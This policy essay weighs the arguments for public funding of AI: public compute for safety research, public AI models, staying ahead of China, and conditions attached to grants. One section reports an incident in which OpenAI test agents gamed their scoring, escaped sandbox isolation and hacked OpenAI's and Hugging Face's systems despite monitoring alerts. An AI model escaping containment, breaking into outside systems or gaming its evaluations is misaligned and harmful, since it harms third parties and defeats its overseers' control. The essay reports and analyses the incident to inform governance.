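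The other reason for publicly owned computers is that they let researchers work independently of AI developers. A developer's own safety researchers may be excellent, but the company decides what they study and publish. Interconnects' *Saving the National AI Research Resource & my AI policy outlook*, written in late 2024, lists outside testing of closed models among the reasons for keeping the US research resource. The pilot offered limited independence because its computing power and model access came mainly from company donations, according to Sitaraman and Parek. A researcher who depends on donated access to a model might hesitate to embarrass the donor.

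Interconnects also warns against spreading public compute too thinly. Everyone with an old problem and a new AI technique will apply, and a programme that tries to satisfy them all won't have enough for experiments on language models. Interconnects would delay large models for weather and the physical sciences until the public has some insight into the technology behind the AI boom. This is hard for a public funder to do because it means telling many scientists that their work matters less.

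Few results so far show what reserving compute for safety would achieve. The poisoning study and Geodesic Research's work on stories about deceptive AI both produced findings that a developer could use when choosing training data, but both ran on a general-purpose machine and involved UK AISI. They show that public compute can support useful safety research when a capable partner is involved, but not how much more a reserved share would produce or whether researchers could have rented the same chips commercially.

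### Public AI

Some people want public institutions to build and run AI systems as well as test them. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use "public AI" to mean infrastructure and institutions that keep models accessible, sustainable and governed in the public interest. They start from the problem that anyone can download an open model, but few people have the chips and engineers to adapt it and run it for many users. They propose public funding for models throughout their life, access for people outside the large technology companies, and hosting by accountable bodies such as universities and national laboratories. They also want private companies to commit to openness, safety and community control.

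Most of their case is about access and democracy, but some of it is relevant to safety. They write that open models are often less safe than closed ones because volunteers and underfunded organisations can't sustain the necessary testing and monitoring. Developers also make many decisions that affect safety when they choose the training data, long before outsiders see the model. A public institution could pay for the testing and let outsiders examine the data.

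One objection is that regulation would be a better tool, since a law can make a private developer open its records without the state having to train a model. Tan and colleagues' account of outside auditing offers a partial answer. Researchers often can't verify which version of a model they are testing, or whether it behaves the same way for customers, and the company can monitor their work and withdraw their access. An institution that ran its own model would avoid these problems, but it would still know little about private competitors' models, where the most dangerous capabilities are likely to appear first. A law giving inspectors full access would be more useful for those models.

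Building its own AI could also make a government better at regulating the technology. Sitaraman and Parek warn that a state that outsources its AI work may lose its understanding of the technology, and then struggle to act independently of its contractors or even to write good contracts. On this view, a government builds a public model partly to train its officials, and the model doesn't need to be the best in the world.

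Public models have generally been some way behind the best. A research collaboration trained BLOOM, an open language model, on a French public supercomputer to reproduce the kind of model OpenAI had built. Several European countries then used public machines to train models for their own languages. Tan and colleagues say this divided the available compute among so many projects that none had enough to create a frontier model. Being behind the frontier makes these models less dangerous, but also less useful for studying dangers that appear only there.

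Deciding whether to release a public model openly would be harder if the model were more powerful. Egan and colleagues note that a model able to automate catastrophic cyberattacks would be virtually impossible to take back once a developer had openly released it. Supporters of public AI who also worry about catastrophe would have to decide at what level of capability a public institution should stop publishing its models.

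### How much spending the argument supports

UK AISI could test both Astra models even though no British-owned company builds anything comparable. The 2026 Budget gave the institute an extra £120 million. On a separate line, it gave £140 million to the Sovereign AI unit, which invests in British AI companies. Ministers could have approved either without the other. The need for testers is therefore a reason to fund testers, and anyone who uses it to argue for a national AI champion has to explain the connection.

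A domestic AI industry might supply the experts a government needs, because designing a good evaluation takes much the same expertise as training a frontier model. Egan and colleagues argue that Europe's shrinking pool of competitive AI firms has left it less able to understand and test for new risks. But a domestic industry would also compete with the government for those experts. In 2025 the best-paid job in the US government's AI evaluation budget paid $164,000, while OpenAI's evaluation team offered $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares. Raising the government salary would address that gap directly. Britain isn't a clean test of whether a government institute can do without a local industry, because Google DeepMind is based in London.

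AI capacity might also give governments bargaining power. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that UK AISI's access to models before release has been under threat, and when Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 within the United States, the institute's expertise did not help it get the model. A country with its own chips, data centres or models might have something to offer in exchange. This is the better argument for broader capability funding, but it depends on whether foreign companies and governments would trade access for what the country has built. A start-up with a specialised medical model probably wouldn't persuade Anthropic to share its most restricted system.

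Some capability funding is itself meant for protection. The Budget put £60 million into the first phase of a national Cyber Shield, which will develop AI agents to defend computer networks. Officials can use the Zero Energy results to justify this spending. Canada's purchase of shares in Cohere needs a different justification, such as jobs or independence from American suppliers. For a shared machine like Isambard-AI, the safety argument justifies only the computing time used for evaluation and safety research.

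## The case for public investment to stay ahead of rival states

Competition with another state gives governments a different reason to pay for more powerful AI. The US government makes this argument about China. The administration says on the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* page that America is in a race for "super intelligence" (its official term for AI since September 2026) and intends to win. It expects whoever builds the largest AI ecosystem to "set the global standards and reap the economic and security rewards". In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, told Congress that more than 15 federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, a programme for using AI in scientific research. Republican members defended the programme as a way to keep ahead of China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US pushes AI science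 race against China* (2026).

The case for staying ahead of rival states is mostly about wealth and power, but it can also be made on the grounds of AI risk. If several states can build very powerful AI, one country holding back won't prevent it from being built, though it will affect who builds it first and perhaps when. A developer with a comfortable lead can stop to fix a dangerous model and still be ahead afterwards, while one that is level with its rival can't, or thinks it can't. The leading country also has more bargaining power to get others to accept limits. On this view, public money for chips and power stations contributes to safety, provided the leading country uses its lead carefully.

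### How long a lead could last

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for "pacing" AI development. They were concerned about automated AI research, in which AI systems build the next AI systems. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, responded in August with a report that combines preparing for pacing with extending the American lead over China.

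Under IFP's definition of pacing, the government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Companies that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff from that research into spreading existing AI more widely, making further automation safer, or strengthening society's defences. IFP thinks AI could still improve much faster than it does today. A longer lead would make such a policy easier to justify, because American companies could redirect their compute without letting China overtake them.

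IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China, which puts its models about eight months ahead. The American advantage in producing AI compute is much larger, at 50 to 100 times, but much of it is lost because the US government has approved sales of some powerful chips to China, smugglers bring in more, foundries may be supplying Chinese front companies, and Chinese developers rent American chips in other countries. The White House has asserted that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, the best Chinese model at the time of IFP's report, on Nvidia chips in Thailand. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule intended to block such remote access, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026).

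Closing the gaps could raise the compute advantage to well over a hundredfold and add several months to the lead. Stopping adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a competitor's better one, might add another seven months, though that figure is an American industry estimate. IFP thinks the lead could exceed two years in the best case. The lead grows much more slowly than the compute advantage. If each tenfold increase in compute advantage adds eight months, a hundredfold advantage gives a lead of only about sixteen months.

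Most of these measures are not public investment. Export controls and action against distillation extend America's lead by slowing China, so they don't bring dangerous capabilities closer. A subsidy for American developers extends the lead by speeding up the country already in front, which leaves less time for safety work before dangerous capabilities exist. Someone could therefore accept IFP's whole argument and still prefer the controls to the subsidy.

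IFP wants public money for electricity. China generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States last year, and a shortage could stop American companies from using the chips they have. IFP would expand a $2.5 billion federal programme that reduces the risk of building transmission lines by acting as a guaranteed customer. It also wants CAISI to receive at least $84 million a year, and it wants a highly secure government data centre to protect model weights, the files containing a model's learned numbers. RAND, a research organisation, estimates that a full-scale version of the data centre would cost $277–345 million.

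### The governance window

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, model how far a developer can pull ahead by spending more. They compare a leader whose budget keeps growing with a "meek" developer who always spends the same small amount, $1,000 in their main example. Both follow a scaling law, an equation linking compute to performance:

L = 1070 × C⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵ + 1.7

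C is the compute used in training and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. The loss cannot fall below 1.7. Every tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above 1.7, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

Better chips and algorithms make each dollar go about 3.9 times further every year for both developers. The leader also increases its spending about 3.6-fold each year. It pulls away at first, but as it nears the floor, further spending achieves less and the small-budget developer catches up. With the default figures, the gap peaks a little over three years after the small budget was enough to build the best model. With an older estimate of the scaling law, it peaks after about ten years.

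While the gap is wide, there may be what Gundlach and colleagues call a "governance window". Only a few large organisations have advanced systems, so regulators know whom to regulate, and trusted developers can design safety procedures before everybody has similar models. A careful organisation that invested very heavily would get advanced models much earlier than the public and have longer to study them. Gundlach and colleagues therefore suggest that speeding up AI could improve safety if the window's benefits are large enough.

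The model assumes that developers train on a fixed body of human text, that improvements in chips and algorithms reach everyone, and that lower loss means greater ability. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether the model applies to systems that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, and frontier developers now use a lot of compute on such training. They also note that a small difference in loss might matter a lot when AI systems compete directly. Their evidence shows that AI models that are cheap to run have been catching up with the best, but it is inconclusive for those that are cheap to train.

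China has perhaps a tenth of America's compute and a growing budget, so it isn't a meek developer either. Any lead over China therefore wouldn't last as long as the lead over ordinary users, and more money might not extend it much. In the paper's model, the gap hardly changed when the leader's spending stopped growing after five years.

They call the window a "double-edged sword" because the small group with the best systems could use it to accumulate power. Once it closes, individuals could have access to dangerous abilities such as help with designing biological weapons, and limits on the largest training runs might no longer prevent this. A government that used the window to build vaccine factories would still benefit from them afterward, but rules that worked only because three companies had the technology would stop working.

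### National and allied projects

The best-known proposal for winning the race came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon would give AI supplies a "DX rating", which puts orders first in the military's priority system. The recommendation contained no safety condition. All 12 commissioners approved the report. Martina and Tong (2024) reported in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* that one of them, Jacob Helberg, argued that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

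The commission's 2026 report again emphasised AI and chips, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). UA.News reports that the report attributes the remaining gap in compute mainly to export restrictions, which fits IFP's emphasis on controls better than a crash programme. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Unlike the nuclear laboratories, a government AI project would have to buy or take over private companies' expertise and chips.

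In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies build frontier AI together with companies. He expects a training run in 2030 to use up to 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 and to need a data centre drawing about five gigawatts, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, which few companies could afford. The partners would start with a pilot project, increase investment in light of its results, absorb the remaining frontier projects and eventually reach agreements with adversaries. Belfield thinks a shared project could be more legitimate, more secure and harder to misuse than one run by a technology company or a single state.

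Belfield's proposal comes with limits. Governments would regulate frontier training, an international agency would monitor those governments, and only countries with certified rules could import the best chips. A state that adopted only the joint project would lose much of the safety case for the plan. Belfield wrote before President Trump revoked the reporting rule for large training runs. He concedes that the plan is much less compelling if better algorithms make it possible to train frontier models without enormous data centres. IFP thinks the compute needed to reach a given level of ability may be falling at least tenfold a year.

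*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out seven features that would make a US government AGI project safer, but takes no position on whether the government should run one. The first is a system for technical staff to report to the project's leadership at fixed intervals, whenever training compute rose by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. An emergency channel could copy CRITIC, the American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

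Staff as well as leaders could trigger a pause, and each new stage would require a positive argument that it was safe. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to refuse a training run. The project would also have internal auditors, a separate team to estimate the risk of catastrophe, a division to track rivals and plan for crises, and researchers working on ways to verify international agreements. It would limit what AI systems could do in its own research.

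Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the leadership to remain free to abandon rapid development if the evidence shows that nobody can build AGI safely in time. That would be difficult in a programme that Congress had created for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The board could refuse a training run, but the project would then have failed at its stated purpose.

### Whether China is running the same race

A national programme might also prompt China to speed up. Supporters of the lead argument reply that China would build powerful AI anyway, but whether that is true depends on China's goals. A 2026 analysis from Brookings, a Washington think tank, finds that Chinese policymakers and companies focus more on efficient models, wide adoption and uses in the physical world than on reaching AGI. Limited access to compute and capital is part of the reason. Some companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do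 talk about AGI.

The blogger Scott Alexander describes a similar Chinese strategy in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten). China accepts being somewhat behind on models while it develops its own chips, copies American advances and quickly puts AI into factories and drones. If he is right, how fast China advances depends partly on how good the best American models are. In a joint congressional report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Public money that produces a better American model would then help China too, unless somebody stops the copying.

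The same report recommends building an American alternative to China's popular open models. That might win customers back, but it can't preserve a technical lead, because Chinese developers could download the American model as well.

The lead may already be too thin to give up much of it for safety. Rogelberg (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found China had nearly closed the gap in Arena scores, which come from users comparing chatbots' answers. Those comparisons may miss differences in difficult work such as hacking or research. IFP estimates a longer lead of eight months, but even that leaves no room for a long pause.

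Alexander considers the opposite worry, that too large a lead would make China treat self-sufficiency in chips as its top priority instead of roughly its fifth. He dismisses keeping the lead small now to make it bigger later. IFP recommends that the US keep talking to the Chinese government while extending the lead, because Chinese companies will eventually face the same dangers and both governments have an interest in managing them.

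### What safety rules would cost

Alexander estimates the cost of AI regulation to test the claim that it would let China win the AI race. The laws he considers, such as California's, mostly involve publishing and reporting duties, whistleblower protection and tests for catastrophic abilities. He guesses that the testing might cost a company $25 million, or about 0.1% of the $25 billion or more needed to train GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the cost closer to 1%. He allows another 1% for the next round of demands, including outside audits. A 2% cost would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8 times.

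Chip exports matter far more in his comparison. Using an earlier IFP projection for 2026, he writes that America would add 31 times as much compute as China if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if it allowed large direct sales. Some safety rules might even extend the lead, since protecting model weights keeps out spies and tracking chips makes smuggling harder. A modest rule that prevented an early disaster could also spare the industry much harsher rules later.

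If a tenfold compute advantage is worth eight months, losing 2% of it means losing about two days. These are rough guesses, but the loss could be several times larger without changing the conclusion for these laws.

The estimate doesn't cover the measures a government might want in an emergency. A rule that delayed development by one month would use up an eighth of an eight-month lead, and moving a large share of a company's chips from research to safety could use up more. Alexander accepts that much stricter rules could one day affect the race, especially once China has solved its chip shortage. He is also more worried about laws like Colorado's, which burden schools, hospitals and small firms that use AI, because he expects China to compete hardest on adoption.

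### What would have to be true for a lead to improve safety

A country can use its lead in AI to go faster instead of spending more time on safety. IFP writes that American companies "could" move compute from automated research to safety, but leading developers already use more compute on their next models than on serving customers. A company also can't rely on the national lead to protect its position if it slows down alone. If OpenAI stopped for three months, Google or Anthropic might overtake it well before a Chinese company did. Using the lead for safety therefore requires a rule or an agreement that covers every American frontier developer.

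No arrangement yet commits anyone to slow down AI development at a particular point. In a voluntary accord signed in September 2026, the leading companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that they are due to have the auditors in place by the end of the year and that an independent committee is to meet by 31 January 2027. It adds that Trump insists AI development can't be slowed. The government's new Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report to him on AI risks, standards for advanced models, and the dangers of excessive regulation. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group may consider whether companies should have to notify the government of security breaches.

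That point would have to be settled in advance, because a company close to a breakthrough has the most to lose by stopping. IFP gives the example of an AI system that finds an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. Safety researchers would also need to know how to use the extra months, and the lead would have to survive attempts at theft. IFP says companies can't currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing their model weights, and a theft could erase most of the lead at once.

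If the United States slowed down, it and China would eventually each want evidence that the other was doing the same. IFP suggests that simple power meters might show whether a data centre is training a model or answering users' questions, since training tends to draw electricity in large, synchronised peaks. It is unclear whether the meters would still work if the operator tried to disguise the training.

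## The case for funding AI only together with limits on harmful use

A government that funds AI, whether to understand its risks or to stay ahead of China, must also decide what to ask for in return. Supporters of pairing funding with limits would ask for enforceable limits on harmful use. Economists who study industrial policy call such terms conditionality. Mazzucato and Rodrik (2023), in *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities*, define it narrowly, as a requirement that a firm do something extra that it would normally regard as a cost, such as training workers or reducing pollution. Exporting more in return for an export subsidy doesn't count, because that is what the subsidy paid for.

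By that definition, much of what Cohere promised Canada hardly counts as a condition. The company wanted the money partly to pay for computing, and it was already working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute when it agreed to keep doing so. A promise not to sell its models for mass surveillance, with a penalty for breaking it, would be a condition that limits harmful use.

### Why tie the money to limits

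The first argument is that public money gives governments leverage, because a company that wants it has a reason to accept terms it would otherwise fight. *Regulating via Conditionality* (Bulfone, Ergen and Maggor, 2025) describes subsidies as "carrots" that can win companies' agreement to regulatory "sticks", and presents conditions as one of the few tools left to governments facing very powerful companies. Conditions work better the more a company needs the state. In the paper's account, South Korea's exporters, who relied on state help to compete abroad, accepted more discipline than India's protected manufacturers. Purchasing may offer more leverage than grants. Governments buy about $13 trillion of goods and services a year, according to the IMF's *Policy with a Purpose* (2024). AI accounts for very little of that, but a company hoping to sell to hospitals, schools and ministries could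 lose a lot of business by refusing their terms.

A government's leverage also declines over time. Before signing a funding agreement, it can withhold the money. A few years later, the company has built its data centre and hospital staff have organised their work around its software, so a new limit would disrupt people who have done nothing wrong. Bulfone and colleagues describe a sequence of subsidies followed by regulation, but this works only if the state can still withdraw its support.

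In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) finds a similar timing problem in OpenAI's proposal for a federal AI law. Congress could override state safety laws immediately, but the federal tests meant to replace them rely on methods nobody has developed yet, so neither system would work in the meantime. Public investment can create the same gap, because a ministry can order chips this year while the agency enforcing the limits may need several years to hire staff and design tests.

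A state also bears some responsibility for what it pays for. Sastry and colleagues expect most universities and non-profits to use subsidised compute well, but conclude that it still needs oversight, because poorly supervised funding in other fields has paid for unjustifiably risky or unethical research. The state's responsibility depends on how closely it is involved. Few people would blame a transport ministry when bank robbers escape on a public road, because the ministry doesn't choose the drivers. A funder that selects a project, reads its plans and pays for its training run is much more involved. But if the company would have built the same model anyway, refusing the grant only keeps the government out of the project and doesn't make anyone safer.

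The remaining argument is about public consent. Customers who dislike what an AI company does can stop paying, but taxpayers can't. Limits would at least assure taxpayers who object to autonomous weapons that their money won't fund them. The AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* presents conditions as a way for Congress to regain authority over this spending. Supporters of investment also have a reason to care about consent. Fist, Khan and colleagues warn in IFP's August proposals, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, that a backlash against AI could lead to poorly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres. Limits that people trust might prevent such a backlash. To obtain consent, officials would have to let the public read the terms rather than settle them in private, and preferably a legislature would vote on them.

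### Five ways to attach limits

A doctoral student with a few hours of GPU time should need less scrutiny than a company training a frontier model. While officials were still designing the shared US pool of compute, Heim and Anderljung (2022) suggested that review should become stricter as a project asks for more compute. Their proposal appeared in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an Oxford non-profit.

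Researchers with a small project would describe their plans and sign a code of conduct, and officials would spot-check whether they were using the machines as described. A large project would go through a longer review, follow the federal risk management framework for AI, and have policies for publishing and using the model. It might also need an outside audit or red teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. Alternatively, its developers could open the model to a few dozen researchers first and pay them for any flaws they found.

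Heim and Anderljung chose compute as the measure because more of it tends to produce more capable models, which have more uses, good and bad. They wrote that considering only a model's intended uses "is not sufficient". Someone could repurpose a drug-discovery tool to design toxic chemicals, and developers often can't predict what a large general-purpose model will be able to do. They would still apply stricter rules in sensitive fields such as health care and biometric identification.

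They suggested setting the thresholds as a fraction of the compute used to train the best current models. That would keep the rules from becoming outdated, but it would also loosen them. The compute used for the best models was then doubling about every six months, a pace that would raise the thresholds 64-fold in three years. A project that once needed a full review would soon need only a form. A government worried about what a model can do, rather than how it compares with the best models, would also need an absolute threshold.

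A grant or contract can also prohibit particular uses. Bulfone and colleagues distinguish between hard-coded conditions, which set precise requirements that a funder can check, and soft-coded ones, which change how a company makes decisions or what it discloses. For example, a funder could set a hard-coded ban on serving customers whose identity the company hasn't checked, or a soft-coded condition that gives the government a seat on the board. The board seat is harder to enforce, but it could help with a misuse that nobody foresaw when they signed the contract. For models with high potential for misuse, Heim and Anderljung would rely partly on technical controls. Researchers would send requests to a copy of the model run by a separate host, who would watch for suspicious activity.

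Third, a funder could make an audit a condition of subsidy. It could ask for a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Sastry and colleagues suggest that subsidised compute could encourage developers to build safely. A discount for developers who pass an audit would be one way to do this.

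The value of an audit depends on what the auditors check. Khan notes that under OpenAI's proposal, auditors would check whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026) has a section on audits by independent verification organisations. Khan thinks government assessors might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers.

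Governments could also reserve a fixed share of every programme's computing time, say 10%, for safety research. The rule is simple, but it gives programme managers a reason to relabel ordinary work as safety research. Sastry and colleagues point out that extra compute is useful only to people who know what to do with it, so some of the share might go unused in the early years. Carrying unused time over to later safety projects would stop managers from reclaiming it for other work.

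The strictest design releases money only when a particular rule is in force. For example, a parliament might approve £1 billion for compute but forbid the ministry to spend it until a law on AI safety disclosures takes effect. Anyone who wanted the compute would then have a reason to help pass the law. The choice of rule matters because some rules take years to finish. Khan observes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, it is still not settled which incidents companies must report. A duty to publish safety frameworks would be quicker to introduce because companies and California's law already provide templates.

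### A hypothetical grant

Suppose a start-up asks a government for £20 million to train a model that finds and repairs flaws in software. The same model could help a criminal exploit those flaws. The planned training run is above the programme's threshold, so the application gets the full review. In its safety case, the company explains who will have access and how it will keep attackers out. The reviewers approve the project but refuse to let the company publish the model's weights.

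The contract allows the company to serve only customers whose identity it has checked, and those customers may scan only systems they own or have permission to test. The model must run on a public supercomputer, whose operator keeps the access records. The government pays £5 million for a small trial version, and another £8 million for the full model once outside testers have examined the trial version. It pays the testers £2 million directly. The company receives the last £5 million after it has complied with the contract for six months.

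Four months after launch, a spot check finds 30 customers whose identity nobody has checked. AI Now's proposed conditions for data centres mostly concern energy, jobs and executive pay, but its enforcement rules would work here too. Under those rules, a company's own statement wouldn't count as proof of compliance, and the government would automatically reclaim money in proportion to the breach. In this case, the operator's records confirm the breach. The government blocks the 30 accounts, withholds the final £5 million and reclaims £1.3 million, which is 10% of the £13 million it has already paid. If the company did it again, it would lose the grant, have to repay everything with interest and become ineligible for future support. The ban would extend to its parent and sister companies so that the owners couldn't apply under another name.

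Withholding the payment is probably a better deterrent than demanding repayment, because a start-up that has spent its grant on salaries may have nothing left to return. Neither penalty would undo a break-in by one of the unchecked customers. The most useful protection is the operator's ability to switch off access, which would be impossible if the company had published the weights.

### Harm without a user

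Almost all of that contract is about customers, so it would do little about harm that arises during development, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses. The models worked as agents in environments that were supposed to be isolated from the internet, and they had weaker safeguards than the public versions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No person directed the attack, and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

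The agents were looking for answers to their test questions, some of which may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they improvised. Most agents already had the answer they needed but continued because they wrongly believed the scoring required more. OpenAI also found that similar cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. Training had reinforced the behaviour, which may have contributed to the attack.

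OpenAI had several chances to stop the attack. One of its teams noticed the message board in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. The agents got into Hugging Face's servers two weeks later. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI linked it to its own agents.

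OpenAI then asked two independent research firms, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, which excludes both earlier warnings. A funding condition that requires audits would therefore need to stop the company from choosing what the auditors examine.

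Existing rules only partly cover internal models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company manages severe risks under California and EU law, applies to models it has released and "in some cases" to models it uses internally. Reserving a share of funding for safety wouldn't have solved the problem either, because testing a model's hacking ability normally counts as safety work, and here the test itself caused the harm. Government testers need similar precautions, as UK AISI found when its own agents harmed outsiders.

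Governments that fund AI therefore have to attach limits on development as well as use. In the hypothetical grant, the start-up would have to make its safety case before training the full model, covering training, internal tests and deployment. The contract would require secure isolation for every test. If an agent reached the internet without permission, the company would have to stop the test and tell the government within a day, and the government could prevent the test from resuming. These terms would apply to all the company's advanced models, since it could otherwise use private money for its riskiest experiments.

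Fist and colleagues describe a bill that would require some of this, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026. Developers would have to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If that period had started with the alert on 27 June, the government would have heard about it by 30 June, eleven days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. But staff who saw no need to stop the test might not have considered the alert a critical incident. A duty to report any unauthorised internet connection would depend less on their judgment.

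Somebody also needs the power to act on such a report. Khan notes that under OpenAI's proposal, the federal evaluator couldn't block a release, and a developer could release its model if the evaluator missed its deadline. Anthropic has proposed letting the government block or reverse deployments that fail its tests. Even this power would come too late for an incident like this one, unless "deployment" included a company's use of a model in its own research. After the attack, OpenAI quarantined the model, delayed its frontier training runs and set stricter requirements for models throughout their development. OpenAI took these steps voluntarily, but a funding contract or a law could require them in advance.

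### Refusal, delay and political control

The companies building the most dangerous models need grants least, so OpenAI or Google could turn down a research subsidy and carry on as before. But rich companies accept other kinds of help, and a government could attach limits to that help. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists tax credits, help with foreign sales, and federal backing for a $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear plant at Three Mile Island that will power Microsoft's data centres. A company would weigh the limits against the value of the help. It might accept two months of extra testing in return for a grid connection that came two years sooner, but not in return for a small grant.

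If only the careful companies accept funding with conditions, they alone bear the safety tax, which is the performance a developer gives up to make a system safe. Fist and colleagues want policies to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious developers. A subsidy can compensate the careful companies but can't bind the others, so limits on every frontier developer have to be set by law. Some companies may not resist such a law. In September, Lehane (2026) announced in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. OpenAI will presumably try to shape those requirements, but its position makes it harder to argue that binding rules are politically impossible. Funding conditions would still be useful for universities and start-ups, which have fewer alternatives to public money.

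Conditions can also slow useful research. Mazzucato and Rodrik warn that a "shopping list" of them can stifle innovation, and recommend setting a clear goal while letting recipients decide how to reach it. AI Now's list includes renewable electricity at every hour of the day, childcare for workers and a $5 million cap on executives' pay. AI Now opposes most of these subsidies, so it might not object if the conditions led companies to turn the money down. A government that wants more computing power for cancer research would want companies to accept the money, and should probably leave such goals to general labour and energy law. GovAI's tiers would help because most researchers would face only a short form and an occasional check. Universities rarely have staff who specialise in AI audits, so the funder could pay for audits out of the safety share.

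Setting a goal and leaving the method open is harder in AI safety than in Mazzucato and Rodrik's example, the Apollo programme. Everybody could see whether the astronauts had reached the Moon, but Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure the risk of losing control of an AI system. For now, funders may have to require specific precautions, such as isolating test systems, and accept that some will prove unnecessary.

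Officials can also use vague conditions against people they dislike. Khan notes that OpenAI's proposal never defines "severe risk", although its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability rely on the term. If a grant banned "harmful use" without saying what that meant, a minister could cut off a university whose research had embarrassed the government. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that disputes over the use of AI can already threaten a company's access to government business.

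A government may also be able to rewrite the terms later. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) objected that a proposed US rule would change the conditions of every federal award at once, on an eighteen-week timeline. It was objecting to rushed implementation, but a new administration could use the same power to replace limits on surveillance with limits on research it considers unpatriotic.

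Precise, published terms that stay fixed for the life of a grant would make this harder, especially if recipients could appeal to a court. But fixed terms can't deal with a dangerous ability that appears halfway through a project. As a compromise, the contract could state which test results trigger stricter safety terms, and an outside evaluator could run the tests. The limits could then change when the model did, but a minister couldn't change them at will.

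## How much public money adds to the speed of frontier AI

The largest AI developers seem to need very little public money. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). The US government has committed just over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, about 0.7% of what the four companies planned to spend. IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* suggests that the government can't match industry's spending on compute, and might do better to coordinate and reduce risks than to try to lead.

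The two figures measure different things. The $725 billion is one year's spending by four companies on physical assets around the world. These include data centres that will mostly be used to answer customers' questions, and some assets that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The figure leaves out researchers' salaries and everything that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI spend themselves. The $5 billion covers several years, and hardly any of it will be spent on chips for frontier models. It leaves out most of the Pentagon's spending on AI.

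Even if all $5 billion of the Genesis money were new and went on frontier chips in a single year, it would make little difference to the speed of frontier AI. It would add 0.7% to the four companies' spending. At last year's growth rate, their spending rises by that much in a little over four days, so the money would put investment about four days ahead of schedule.

The effect of public money depends on its additionality, which is how much happens that would not have happened without it. A small sum can therefore matter more than a large one that pays for work companies would have done anyway. An estimate of additionality starts with the public spending, subtracts what the recipients would have spent on the same work, adds the private money the programme attracts, and subtracts the private money it drives away.

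### What the Genesis Mission buys

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. In his executive order, he compared it to the Manhattan Project. IFP points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal, while the Department of Energy, which runs Genesis, published 26 challenges, from fusion power to cleaning up nuclear sites.

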